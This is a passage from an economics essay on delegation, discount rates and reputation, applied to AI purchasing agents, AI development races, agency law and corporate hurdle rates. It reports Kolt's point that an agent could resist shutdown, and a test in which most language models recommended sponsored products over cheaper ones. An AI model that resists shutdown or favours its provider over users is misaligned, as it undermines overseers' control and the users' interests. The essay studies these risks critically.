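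A principal can also delegate in order to compete more aggressively, as in a commitment race. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied owners who decide how to pay their managers before the managers compete. Take two producers with costs of $40 a unit, whose product sells at $100 minus their total output. If both maximise profit, each makes 20 units and earns $400. Suppose one owner openly pays its manager partly for sales, so that she will produce 30. The rival does best to cut back to 15, and the first owner earns $450 to the rival's $225, even though its manager is not trying to maximise profit. But the other owner has the same incentive, and when both pay for sales, each makes 24 units and earns $288. Both owners would be better off if neither could delegate in this way.

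### The principal can take back control

McCallum's *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) contains the classic objection. If a government cannot bind itself, a contract with its central bank only moves the temptation, because the government can decline to enforce the contract once people have formed their expectations. The bank's patience or toughness matters only as long as the government leaves the bank alone. This is the third row of the table, with a government in place of the company.

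McCallum argued that economists were wrong to assume that a central bank with no means of binding itself will give in to the temptation to inflate. A bank can respond to booms and slumps without letting inflation run higher on average, so it does not have to choose between flexibility and keeping its word. Similarly, a principal with the power to override a promise might simply refrain, as the head of the online company did.

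McCallum objects that a government would write a good contract for its central bank and then fail to enforce it. In Bilbiie's model, a government that cannot commit itself never chooses the good contract in the first place. It picks one under which the bank does exactly what the government would have done, so inflation stays high. Making the contract costly to change only postpones the problem, unless the government is infinitely averse to changing it.

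Driffill and Rotondi are more hopeful in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*. They assume that a government must bear a cost to replace its central banker. If the banker has suitable incentives, delegation then allows some economies to sustain zero inflation when they otherwise could not. These are economies with relatively high discount rates, where reputation alone is weakest.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what people in each model can remember. In Bilbiie's equilibrium, choices depend only on current conditions, so a government that breaks its word loses no trust later. He concludes that building a reputation matters more than the literature on contracts had suggested. Driffill and Rotondi's result depends on the discount rate, which suggests that in their model the government keeps its word partly because it fears future losses and partly because sacking the banker would itself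 hurt it.

If overriding its agent costs k, the principal leaves the agent alone when the gain from a breach is no more than v/r + k. For the company, v/r is $2.1 million and the gain from a breach is $5 million, so k has to be at least $2.9 million. A principal that discounts at 10% would leave the agent alone even if overriding it cost nothing. So delegation can make up for a principal's impatience, but only to the extent that overriding the agent is expensive, and a large enough gain will still justify the expense.

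Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that shutting down an AI agent may be costly if the agent does high-stakes work, or impractical if it can resist. Either would make the agent's promises more credible. But Kolt treats the principal's ability to stop an agent as one of the main protections against harm, and warns that an agent designed to value its own freedom might resist shutdown. A company could more safely raise k, the cost of overriding its agent, by posting a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks a promise, or by accepting a contract that requires six months' notice before it changes the agent's instructions.

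Suppliers would also have to know about the cost and the agent's objective. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) examined contracts that outsiders cannot see. In the example of the two producers, the rival cut back to 15 units because it expected the other firm's manager to make 30. If the manager's contract is private, her owner can secretly rewrite it so that she makes 22.5 units, which earns the owner about $506 instead of $450. The rival foresees this and doesn't cut back, so each firm makes 20 units, as if neither had delegated. Katz allowed that this result may not hold when the principal cannot get an agent to act just as the principal would.

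AI agents come close to the case in which hidden contracts are useless. Cheong and colleagues observe that an agent's behaviour depends on its training, its safety filters and instructions from the company that built the application, and that even the user cannot inspect any of these. A supplier on the other side of the deal is no better informed. The manufacturer could publish its agent's instructions, but this would help only if the supplier could check that the agent was using them and would still be using them next month.

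### A name that outlives its owner

A much stronger reply to the worry about short-sighted principals is that a company's good name is property, which its owner can sell. *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (Kreps, 1990) considers owners who each run a business for a short time and then pass it on. An owner who is about to retire has no interest in what happens to customers afterwards, but cares about the price of the business. If buyers will pay for the name only while it is intact, protecting it is worthwhile right up to the sale. This reply does not require a patient agent or any limit on overrides.

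The effect can be large. Suppose the owner of the company with $1 million a year in dealings will leave in a year and discounts at 47%. If the name is worth nothing to her when she goes, a breach costs her only next year's dealings, which she values today at $680,000. If she can sell the name for $10 million to a buyer who discounts at 10%, a breach costs her $11 million next year, which she values today at about $7.5 million, so she would turn down the $5 million temptation. The buyer need not plan to stay long either, if he expects to resell the name.

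This argument applies to the manufacturer and its agent. Even if the purchasing manager will soon leave or the shareholders will soon sell, the manufacturer's market value could still give them a reason to keep its promises. If it does, the discount rate that matters is that of the next buyers of the shares.

The argument fails when buyers cannot see that the owner is running the reputation down. If she breaks a promise and nobody finds out until after the sale, she keeps the $5 million and still collects the full price. If the probability that the news gets out before the sale is p, the breach costs her an expected p × $7.5 million, so she keeps her word only if p is at least two-thirds. Stein's managers likewise became short-sighted because buyers of their shares could not see what they had given up. The prospect of a sale can therefore lengthen or shorten an owner's horizon, depending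 on what the buyer can check.

Customers, too, may not notice when a business name changes owners, as in the model in *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999). This is partly why names are worth buying, since customers who knew about the change would want proof of the new owner's quality. But good names cannot go only to good sellers, because customers would then trust those names so completely that bad sellers would want to buy them too.

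In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, Mailath and Samuelson (2001) model a market with competent firms, which can choose to make an effort, and inept ones, which cannot. Customers see only noisy signs of effort. Competent newcomers tend to buy average names, which they can improve. A very good name has little room to improve, and it appeals more to an inept firm, which can live off it while customers slowly learn how poor the firm is. A supplier dealing with a highly regarded name may therefore be dealing with an owner who bought it to profit from it until its reputation fades.

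An AI agent's name can change hands in this sense without a sale. If a company replaces the model behind a purchasing agent, or rewrites its instructions, the agent keeps its name and ratings, and suppliers continue to rely on a record that a different system earned. If the unique identifiers that Hammond and colleagues proposed recorded such changes, they would help suppliers. But they might also lower the resale value of an agent's record, which would give the owner less reason to protect it.

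### Several principals at once

The discussion so far has assumed that one party's discount rate governs. But principals may share the decision, as the members of a board of directors do, or as a user and a developer do when both have shaped an agent's objective. It seems natural to suppose that they would act on a compromise between their rates.

Usually no such rate exists. Suppose two principals have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.95 per year, which correspond to discount rates of 100% and about 5%. They agree to average the weights they give to each future payoff. For a payoff one year away the average is

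(0.5 + 0.95)/2 = 0.725.

For one two years away it is

(0.5² + 0.95²)/2 = 0.576.

The second year of delay therefore multiplies a payoff's weight by 0.576/0.725, or about 0.795. The third year multiplies it by about 0.85, and the factor approaches 0.95 in the distant future. The impatient principal gives distant payoffs almost no weight, so the patient one's preferences largely determine any choice between such payoffs. Together, the two principals discount the first year of delay more steeply than later years, although neither does so alone.

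This affects whether the pair keep their promises. Suppose they must decide whether to sign an agreement that would cost them $100,000 to honour next year and bring in $130,000 of business the year after. Seen from today, the cost is worth $72,500 and the gain about $74,900, so they sign and sincerely mean to honour the agreement. A year later, only the date has changed, but the cost is now immediate and counts in full, while the gain is still a year away and worth only $94,250, so they break their promise.

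Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that when people discount at different rates, any efficient way of combining their preferences, not only averaging, leads to reversals of this kind unless one person's preferences decide everything. Cetemen, Feng and Urgun (2022), in *Renegotiation and Dynamic Inconsistency*, cite this result to explain why a board can be biased towards the present even though each director is consistent over time.

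Cetemen and colleagues find that time-inconsistent preferences have much more effect when they are the principal's than when they are the agent's. In their model, a principal hires an agent to run a project with a fixed end date and cannot see how hard the agent works. Each side may discount inconsistently over time, and each knows how its preferences will shift. The principal can propose a new contract at any time, and the old one stays in force if the agent refuses. The agent's inconsistency matters less because the principal only ever has to motivate the agent's current self, and can do so with ordinary rewards for performance. But a principal whose preferences shift must plan around what its later selves will want to change. If it is biased towards the present, the agent's incentives can rise for most of the contract and fall near the end, or the reverse.

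The model is about a person who must be paid for effort, so it applies only loosely to software, but it points to the same conclusion as the override example. Training an agent to discount consistently will not make its promises consistent if a divided board can renegotiate them. Giving one principal the final word would remove the reversals, but that principal's discount rate would then govern.

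### Whose act is it in law?

The standard summary of agency law in the United States is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. It describes agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Desai and Riedl quote its explanation that the principal keeps the power throughout to assess the agent's work, give the agent instructions and end the relationship. The power of override that worried McCallum is therefore part of what lawyers mean by agency.

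Revoking an agent's authority does not cancel the contracts it has already made. If an agent discloses whom it acts for and stays within its authority, the contract binds the principal. Authority includes whatever the agent reasonably understood its instructions to allow, even if the principal never spelled it out. Desai and Riedl explain that this rule is necessary because nobody could rely on an agent if principals could keep the profitable deals and disown the others. The principal's patience matters less for promises that a court will enforce, because breaking them leads to a claim for damages. Other promises, such as the loose one to the castings supplier, have to rely on reputation for protection.

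An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense because, as Kolt notes, the *Restatement* requires both principal and agent to be persons or organisations with legal capacity. The few decisions so far have treated software as part of the business that uses it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly told him he could claim a discount. The airline refused to pay and argued, as Desai and Riedl report, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives. A civil tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and found the airline responsible for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal handles small claims, its decisions do not bind other courts, and it did not rule on whether an agent can commit a company to a long-term contract.

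If courts continue in this direction, the company that deploys an AI agent will bear the loss when the agent breaks promises made in the company's name. That would give the company a reason to supervise the agent, but it would not settle which of several companies is responsible. Cheong and colleagues point out that a model's trainer, its host, the application's developer and the user all shape what an agent does, so a court may struggle to identify whose decision caused the harm. They also doubt that courts can simply treat the agent as an employee. An employer is liable for an employee's wrongs only if the employee was doing the job at the time, and judges have decided this by asking about personal motives and human failings such as drunkenness, which are no help in judging software.

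Suppliers also need to know who the principal is. When a human agent conceals the principal's identity, the law makes the agent a party to the contract too. One reason the *Restatement* gives is that the other side cannot assess an unknown principal's reputation or ability to pay. An AI agent has no legal capacity and no assets, so suppliers cannot fall back on holding it liable. Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, therefore want developers to train agents to disclose their principals. A supplier needs at least that disclosure to begin guessing at the principal's discount rate.

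Their other concern is loyalty, which affects who sets the agent's objective. They imagine a user who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and picks the $450 offer because its provider has a deal with that seller. Cheong and colleagues report a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Such an agent may be perfectly patient, but on behalf of the provider instead of the user, protecting the provider's long relationship with a seller at the expense of the user's savings.

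Cheong and colleagues argue that human agents behave loyally partly because their future income and reputation depend on it, whereas AI agents have no "reputational capital to protect, no income to lose, no freedom to forfeit". Kolt likewise doubts that social penalties can deter AI agents. He also doesn't think developers should simply make agents care about income or reputation, because an agent that cared about its own wealth would have the same conflict of interest with its principal that agency law exists to control.

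The claim is convincing about motives, but a reputation also helps others predict behaviour, as well as deterring bad behaviour. Suppliers can still learn from an AI agent's record how the system behaves, even if the system is indifferent to that record, provided that nobody has since changed the model or its instructions. Deterrence, however, has to work through people or companies with something to lose. Kolt cites a reply along these lines by Jacob and Shapira, who argue that the producers of AI systems may be very sensitive to their reputations and could train their agents to take reputational penalties into account. The agent would then act on its developer's estimate of the damage from a broken promise, and a more impatient user or manager could still override it.

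## How competitive races can shorten or lengthen planning horizons

A company can act impatiently even if its managers, directors and shareholders are all patient, because a rival may put it out of business before its later dealings arrive. If the company's hazard rate is h a year, a dollar of profit due next year arrives only with probability 1 − h, so its discount factor is

δ = (1 − h)/(1 + r).

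If a principal discounts future payoffs at a rate r per period and has a probability h of losing them each period, a payoff one period away has a weight of δ = (1 − h)/(1 + r). The effective discount rate that gives the same weight is (r + h)/(1 − h). With r at 10% and h at 30%, δ is about 0.64 and the effective rate is about 57%, even though no one's preferences have changed.

The reputational stake is 10v for a company that is certain to survive, but only 1.75v for this one. In the castings example, the stake falls from $1 million to $175,000, so the manufacturer would now break its promise if doing so saved $300,000. Even a 5% chance of failure each year cuts the stake by more than a third, to 6.3v.

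The formula assumes that a failed company's reputation is worth nothing, although a buyer might pay for it. It also assumes that the chance of failure is the same whether or not the company keeps its promises, although in a race a company may need to cut corners to survive.

### Taking risks to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

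A team that succeeds gets 1, and the other teams each get 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. In a disaster, every team gets 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so it gains se each time it wins instead of a rival. But it also runs an extra risk ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives

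s = µ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1. Additional rivals make each team less careful because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to fear from making its own project dangerous, while the benefit of edging ahead stays the same.

If all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, but its safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ, over the runner-up. The runner-up could overtake it by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Doing so would be worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). The leader therefore has to lower s to Δ/e to deter the runner-up. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.4, the leader wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

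The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2 and e = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, because teams that know they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, take extra risks. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. In that case, with e at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

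This model describes risk-taking, not discounting. The race happens once, all the payoffs arrive together, and no team has suppliers or customers to disappoint, so patient and impatient teams would choose the same level of safety. Connecting the model to reputation would require adding a timeline, continuing business and an assumption about what losing teams keep.

Suppose that the race has a probability q of ending in any given year, that losing teams then go out of business, and that a disaster ruins everyone. A team outlasts the race only if it wins and its project succeeds, which has probability s/n when nobody knows anyone's capability. Its hazard rate is therefore

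h = q(1 − s/n).

Let q be 40% and r be 10%. With two teams, as in the top row of the table, s is 1, the hazard rate is 20% and the effective discount rate is about 38%. With five teams, s is 0.4, the hazard rate is 37% and the effective discount rate is 74%. In this example, projects are more dangerous when there are more rivals, and there is less reason to keep promises. These rates would be much lower if losers could keep selling older products.

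### When competitors can cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when AI companies could avoid such a race. They assume that each company would prefer everyone to invest in safety, but that each can gain by moving faster than the rest. A company cooperates if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d,

where p is the probability it gives to its rival cooperating. Its payoffs are a if both cooperate, b if only it does, c if only the rival does, and d if neither does. Cooperation therefore becomes more likely if companies trust each other more, gain more from mutual restraint, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, or suffer more when everyone is careless.

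Trust alone is not enough in a single prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Fines, legal liability and customers who refuse to buy unsafe products help by making defection less profitable. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are the most plausible reason why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, haven't raced to the bottom on safety. Self-regulation may need similar support. Askell and colleagues note that observers generally rate the American nuclear industry's scheme above the chemical industry's, possibly because a government regulator can punish nuclear operators that fall short.

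Repeated interaction also helps, but Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress may make AI development more like a one-off game. The hazard formula gives the same result. In the earlier example with a temptation of 12, keeping one's word required a discount factor of at least about 0.82. A company with a 10% discount rate meets that threshold in a stable market, where its factor is 0.91, but not if it has a 30% chance of failing each year, which lowers the factor to 0.64.

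The race may also be perpetual, with companies competing to stay ahead and those that fall behind able to survive and retaliate. The hazard rate may then be low, though companies that are close together still have reason to hurry. A secure leader has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

### Evidence from structural biology

Scientists who race to publish offer a rare chance to measure what the fear of losing does to careful work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. (The second author is Carolyn Stein, not the Stein who modelled short-sighted managers.)

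In their model, a scientist chooses how long, m, to work on a project with potential P. More time improves its quality, Q(m), but by less and less. Its present value to her is

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂],

where π is her chance of finishing first, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the shares of credit that go to the first and second teams. She should publish once the growth rate of quality has fallen to

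r + w(θ₁ − θ₂)/[πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂],

where w is the rate at which her chance of winning falls as she waits. The second term acts as extra discounting.

Suppose a researcher has a 70% chance of finishing first, and each extra month she takes lowers that chance by 5 percentage points. If the winner took all the credit, the race would add about 7% a month to her discount rate. But Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lose such races receive 21% fewer citations than the winners. If credit follows citations, the race adds only about 1.1% a month.

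To test the model, Hill and Stein used 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. They measured speed as the time between collecting X-ray data on a protein and depositing the finished structure. Their quality index combined the sharpness of the X-ray data, how well the structure fitted the data, and how many of its angles were physically implausible. They estimated each project's potential by predicting its citations from what scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it.

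Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 3.8 percentage points more likely to end in a race than projects at the 10th, from a base of about 6%. Scientists finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those projects was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Structures of important proteins might be worse because those proteins are harder to solve, but controlling for protein size reduced the drop in quality by only about 10%. Structural genomics groups offer a better check. They have less reason to race, because their mission is to map as many kinds of protein as possible and they publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. If difficulty explained the results, these groups should show the same pattern. But the quality of their structures fell much less as potential rose, and they spent slightly longer on high-potential projects.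 Using them as the comparison, Hill and Stein estimated that competition made other scientists finish high-potential projects more than four months sooner and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

In a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists, those who imagined that a rival was very unlikely said they would need 17 months to finish a project, while those who imagined that a rival was very likely said 11 months. The second group also planned slightly fewer quality checks. Researchers in other sciences likewise said they would hurry.

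This is good evidence that the threat of losing a race can make people act as if they were less patient, because the experiment varied only the threat. It is weaker evidence about companies' promises. The scientists risked losing some credit, not their livelihoods, and did not owe a careful result to any particular partner. Other teams made up about three-quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, though Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A supplier that has turned away other customers may not get a second chance.

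### When competition makes the future worth more

A race can also lengthen a company's horizon, because the prospect of leading a market for decades may justify years of losses. In the protein data, too, high-potential projects attracted slightly larger teams.

A company that values the distant future may still break its promises. Suppose the winner of a race will earn W a year forever, and breaking a promise raises a company's chance of winning by x but loses it dealings worth v a year forever. At a discount rate of r, the breach has an expected gain of xW/r and costs v/r. The discount rate cancels out, so the company breaks its promise whenever xW exceeds v. If the prize is $10 million a year, the breach adds 15 percentage points to the chance of winning, and the lost dealings are worth $1 million a year, then even an extremely patient company would break its promise, because the expected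 gain is $1.5 million a year.

The result reverses if companies need trust to win. *Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) models customers who judge a firm by their own experience and can switch to a competitor. Because disappointed customers leave, good firms have a reason to keep making an effort. Suppose a company earns $1 million a year, discounts at 10% and has a 10% chance of failing each year. Its future profits are worth $4.5 million. If a breach of trust would drive away enough customers to raise its annual chance of failure to 30%, they would be worth only $1.75 million, so competition gives the company $2.75 million to protect. The same threat can hurt honest firms, because customers also leave when a good firm has bad luck.

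A company also needs a profit margin worth protecting, as Klein and Leffler (1981) explained in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. Suppose a good product costs C to make and a poor one costs L, and customers cannot tell them apart until after they have paid. A firm that cheats saves C − L once and then loses its margin, p − C, on all later sales, where p is the price. It stays honest only if

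p ≥ C + r(C − L),

where r is now the effective discount rate. If C is $100 and L is $80, a firm that discounts at 10% needs a price of at least $102. At the 57% rate from the hazard example, it needs more than $111.

Intense competition can therefore weaken honesty in two ways, by increasing the margin needed to sustain it and by pushing prices down towards cost. Klein and Leffler answered that firms can compete without eroding the margin by spending on advertising and other assets that lose their value if customers stop trusting the brand. The margin on later sales repays this spending, so the firm makes no excess profit over its lifetime but always has future margins to lose if it loses customers' trust.

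A technical lead can also create a profit margin, because customers will pay more for a better product. In the public-information version of the race model, a larger lead lets the leader take more care. But a lead gives the leader a reason to keep its promises only while customers can still leave, because once they have no realistic alternative, it can disappoint them and keep its margin.

### The expectation of advanced AI

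People who expect AI to transform the economy soon may have a further reason to discount later dealings. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that this belief should raise interest rates whether they expect the transformation to go well or badly. A standard formula shows why:

real interest rate = ρ + γg + z.

Here ρ is people's basic impatience, g is the growth in consumption they expect, γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they grow richer, and z is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, g at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people expect 10% growth instead, the rate rises to 11%, because they see less point in saving for a future in which they will be rich anyway. With growth still at 2%, an 8% yearly chance of extinction also raises the rate to 11%, because savers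 may not live to spend their money.

In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating it.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can bring new goods as well as more of the old ones. If AI leads to cures that nobody can buy today, an extra dollar might be worth more after AI arrives, and people would have reason to save. The argument from extinction is also open to doubt. Someone who borrows heavily because she expects the world to end will have to repay the loan if it doesn't, so few people may act on this belief even if they hold it.

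*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, because wealthier households will then control more of the AI labour that replaces human workers. To gain this advantage, they accept lower productive returns on capital. In the baseline scenarios, the competition raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. High interest rates can therefore occur even when people are planning intensely for the future.

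Whether a promise is kept depends on the beliefs of whoever can break it, and these may differ from the beliefs of investors as a whole, which bond prices reflect. Suppose an executive at an AI company thinks there is a 20% chance each year that AI will make her company's present relationships worthless. If her ordinary discount rate is 10%, her effective rate for those relationships should be about 38%, even if long-term interest rates are low because most investors disagree with her. Certainty about the end date would threaten the promise more than uncertainty. If both sides were sure that their dealings would end in 2030, cooperation would unravel backwards from that date, as in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the promise could fail at any discount rate.

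## What executives say about their horizons, and the return they demand

The 47% hurdle rate in Stein's model follows from assumed values for share sales and for investors' reaction to earnings. When researchers asked executives what they would give up to meet an earnings target, many admitted that they would make small sacrifices. The returns that large companies actually require before they invest average between 11% and 16%, far below 47%.

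### What executives would give up for this quarter's earnings

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed chief financial officers and other senior finance executives. They emailed a questionnaire to 3,174 members of a professional organisation and left paper copies at a New York conference in November 2003. About one in ten responded. Most of the results come from 312 listed companies, which were larger and more profitable than listed companies in general. The researchers also interviewed 20 executives, whom they promised anonymity.

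They asked executives what choices their company might make, within the accounting rules, if it seemed that it might fall short of its desired earnings target near the end of a quarter. Among executives at the public companies, 79.9% agreed that their company might cut discretionary spending, such as R&D, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% agreed that it might delay a new project "even if this entails a small sacrifice in value". Only 7.9% said that it might alter accounting assumptions.

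The word "might" makes these figures hard to interpret, because an executive who had done something only once in ten years could still agree. The first option also doesn't mention any loss of value, and some advertising should be cut. The 55.3% figure is more informative, but it covers only small sacrifices.

Another question was more precise. Executives had to suppose that their company's cost of capital was 12% and that, near the end of the quarter, a project came up with a return of 16% and the same risk as the rest of the business. Analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share, and taking the project would lower this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. The executives then gave the probability that their company would go ahead in four situations:

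| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with the project | Average probability of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

An executive whose company requires more than 16% would refuse the project in every row, so a high hurdle rate cannot explain why the probability of accepting it drops by 21 points when the project would make the company miss the forecast. This comparison is the survey's best evidence that earnings pressure changes decisions. But the amount at stake is small. If the project pays off after one year, refusing it costs the company about $3.60 in present value per $100 of planned investment. We can't tell from the answers whether the same executives would turn down a return of 30% or 47%.

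Graham and colleagues had expected more executives to go ahead in the last row, where the company will miss the forecast badly whatever it does. In Stein's model, investors use every dollar of earnings to judge the business, which is one possible reason for the executives' reluctance. But by that logic, they should have been just as reluctant in the first row.

The survey's best-known figure is that 78% of executives would sacrifice value for smoother earnings. It comes from a question about how large "a sacrifice in value" the company would make "to avoid a bumpy earnings path". 52% chose a small sacrifice, 24% a moderate one, 2% a large one and 22% none. The wording somewhat encourages people to name some sacrifice, and each executive had to decide what "small" meant.

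When asked why they try to meet earnings targets, 86.3% of the executives agreed that it builds credibility with investors and 77.4% that it helps their managers' reputation. Only 40.1% mentioned employees' bonuses. One executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Several explained that investors expect any sound company to find another cent or two, so they conclude that a company that misses its target is hiding something worse. This explanation is very close to the signal-jamming in Stein's model.

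The stock market may not be the only source of pressure. Among the 46 private companies that responded, 86.4% might cut discretionary spending and 59.1% might delay a project. Both shares were slightly higher than among public companies. Private companies worried more about their lenders. 69.6% tried to meet earnings targets partly to avoid breaking their loan conditions, compared with 26.5% of public companies. With so few private companies, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference in behaviour, but a supplier shouldn't assume that a private customer is patient.

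Weak companies also seem less patient. Among public companies, 70.7% of unprofitable ones might delay a project, compared with 50.7% of profitable ones. That fits the earlier point about hazard rates, since unprofitable companies are more likely to fail.

Executives may understate behaviour that makes them look bad, or repeat what they learned at business school. The survey also came soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when admitting to cutting maintenance was probably easier than admitting to adjusting the books.

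A later survey by McKinsey (2014) and the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board asked executives and directors about time horizons more generally, and 79% said they felt the most pressure to deliver financial results within two years. Although 73% thought their company should plan at least three years ahead, only just over half said its managers did. These answers describe pressure and planning rather than discounting. A company can have a ten-year plan and still discount at 50%. A US National Academies committee that studied corporate time horizons found early on that the term had no widely accepted definition.

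### The returns that companies require

Hurdle rates, the minimum returns that companies require from projects, are easier to compare. In practice, companies set them above their cost of capital, which is the average return that their lenders and shareholders require, weighted by how much each group provides. Finance textbooks advise a company to accept any project that returns more than its cost of capital.

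Poterba and Summers (1995), in *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates*, surveyed Fortune 1,000 chief executives in the autumn of 1990. The average hurdle rate was 12.2% after inflation (about 15.6% before adjusting for inflation, if inflation is 3%), distinctly more than shareholders had earned over the previous half-century. The executives also believed their horizons were shorter than those of their main competitors in Europe and especially in Asia, although they were judging their rivals from the outside.

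Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016), in *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates*, matched chief financial officers' answers to their companies' financial records to calculate each company's cost of capital themselves. The 127 companies had an average hurdle rate of 15% and an average cost of capital of about 8%, according to Kellogg Insight's *Why Do Companies Turn Down Profitable Investments* (2017), a summary from two of the researchers' university.

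*Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) uses conference calls rather than a questionnaire. The research team read 74,000 paragraphs from calls held between 2002 and 2021, in which managers spoke to analysts and investors. In 2014, for example, the software company Intuit gave its cost of capital as 9% to 9.5% and its hurdle rate as 15%. Across 1,284 companies, the stated hurdle rate averaged 15.7%, while companies' own estimates of their cost of capital averaged 8.4%. Managers have reason to report these numbers accurately, because analysts can compare them with later results and lawyers can use them in securities lawsuits. But only about 1% of calls included a hurdle rate, and the companies that gave one were mostly large.

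More than half of the gap between hurdle rates and the cost of capital may come from the way companies count overhead. Suppose a new shop costs $100, returns $116 a year later and takes up $4 of head-office work. A company records a return of 16% if it leaves out the head-office work and 12% if it includes it. A company that leaves it out therefore needs a hurdle rate four points higher to accept the same projects. Gormsen and Huber could confirm that a company had counted all overhead for 15% of the rates they collected. Those rates averaged 11.5%, only about three points above the average cost of capital. Since the earlier surveys found averages close to 15.7%, they may well overstate the true hurdle rate for the same reason.

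Companies appear to act on the hurdle rates they announce. When the gap between a company's hurdle rate and its cost of capital grew by one percentage point, its investment over the following year was lower by 0.8% of its capital.

### Why a high hurdle rate need not mean impatience

A company may reject a good project because it lacks people to run it. A company with an 8% cost of capital may turn down a 12% return if it expects a 20% project next year and has only one team that could manage either. Jagannathan and colleagues found that companies with high hurdle rates tended to have plenty of cash and little debt, and that those reporting a shortage of management or staff set their hurdle rates further above their cost of capital. Desperation for quick returns seems unlikely to explain this pattern, since companies with plenty of cash have less reason to be desperate.

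Waiting can also be valuable because it brings information. Suppose a company with a 10% cost of capital can spend $100 on a machine that will earn either $17 or $7 a year forever, with equal probability, and that it will learn which next year. The expected return is 12%, and investing now is worth $120 − $100 = $20. If the company waits, it will invest only if the machine will earn $17, for a gain of $70. Because that gain has a 50% chance and comes a year later, it is worth about $32 today, so the company should wait. With the same uncertainty, investing immediately is better only if the expected return is at least about 14%, so even a perfectly patient manager would use a hurdle rate of about 14% here. Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan (2011), in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*, found that measures of the value of waiting explained 35% of the variation in hurdle rates.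 Growing companies used higher rates even though their cost of capital was lower.

Risk is another explanation, and it reflects worse on managers. Investors already demand compensation for risks that affect the whole market, and they can protect themselves against a single company's bad luck by holding many stocks. Yet companies also raise their hurdle rates for risks specific to them. Kellogg Insight suggests that managers may be protecting their careers, since a failure that affects only their company is harder to blame on the economy. This would be a conflict between managers and shareholders over risk rather than time.

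A high hurdle rate may also correct for over-optimistic forecasts. If the people who propose projects overstate returns by four points, a 16% hurdle rate will let through projects that actually return 12%. Gormsen and Huber don't rule this out, but they found that companies with hurdle rates one point higher reported project returns about 1.3 points higher. If high hurdle rates only offset optimism, those companies would not earn more. The test used only 211 project returns, all of which managers had chosen to mention.

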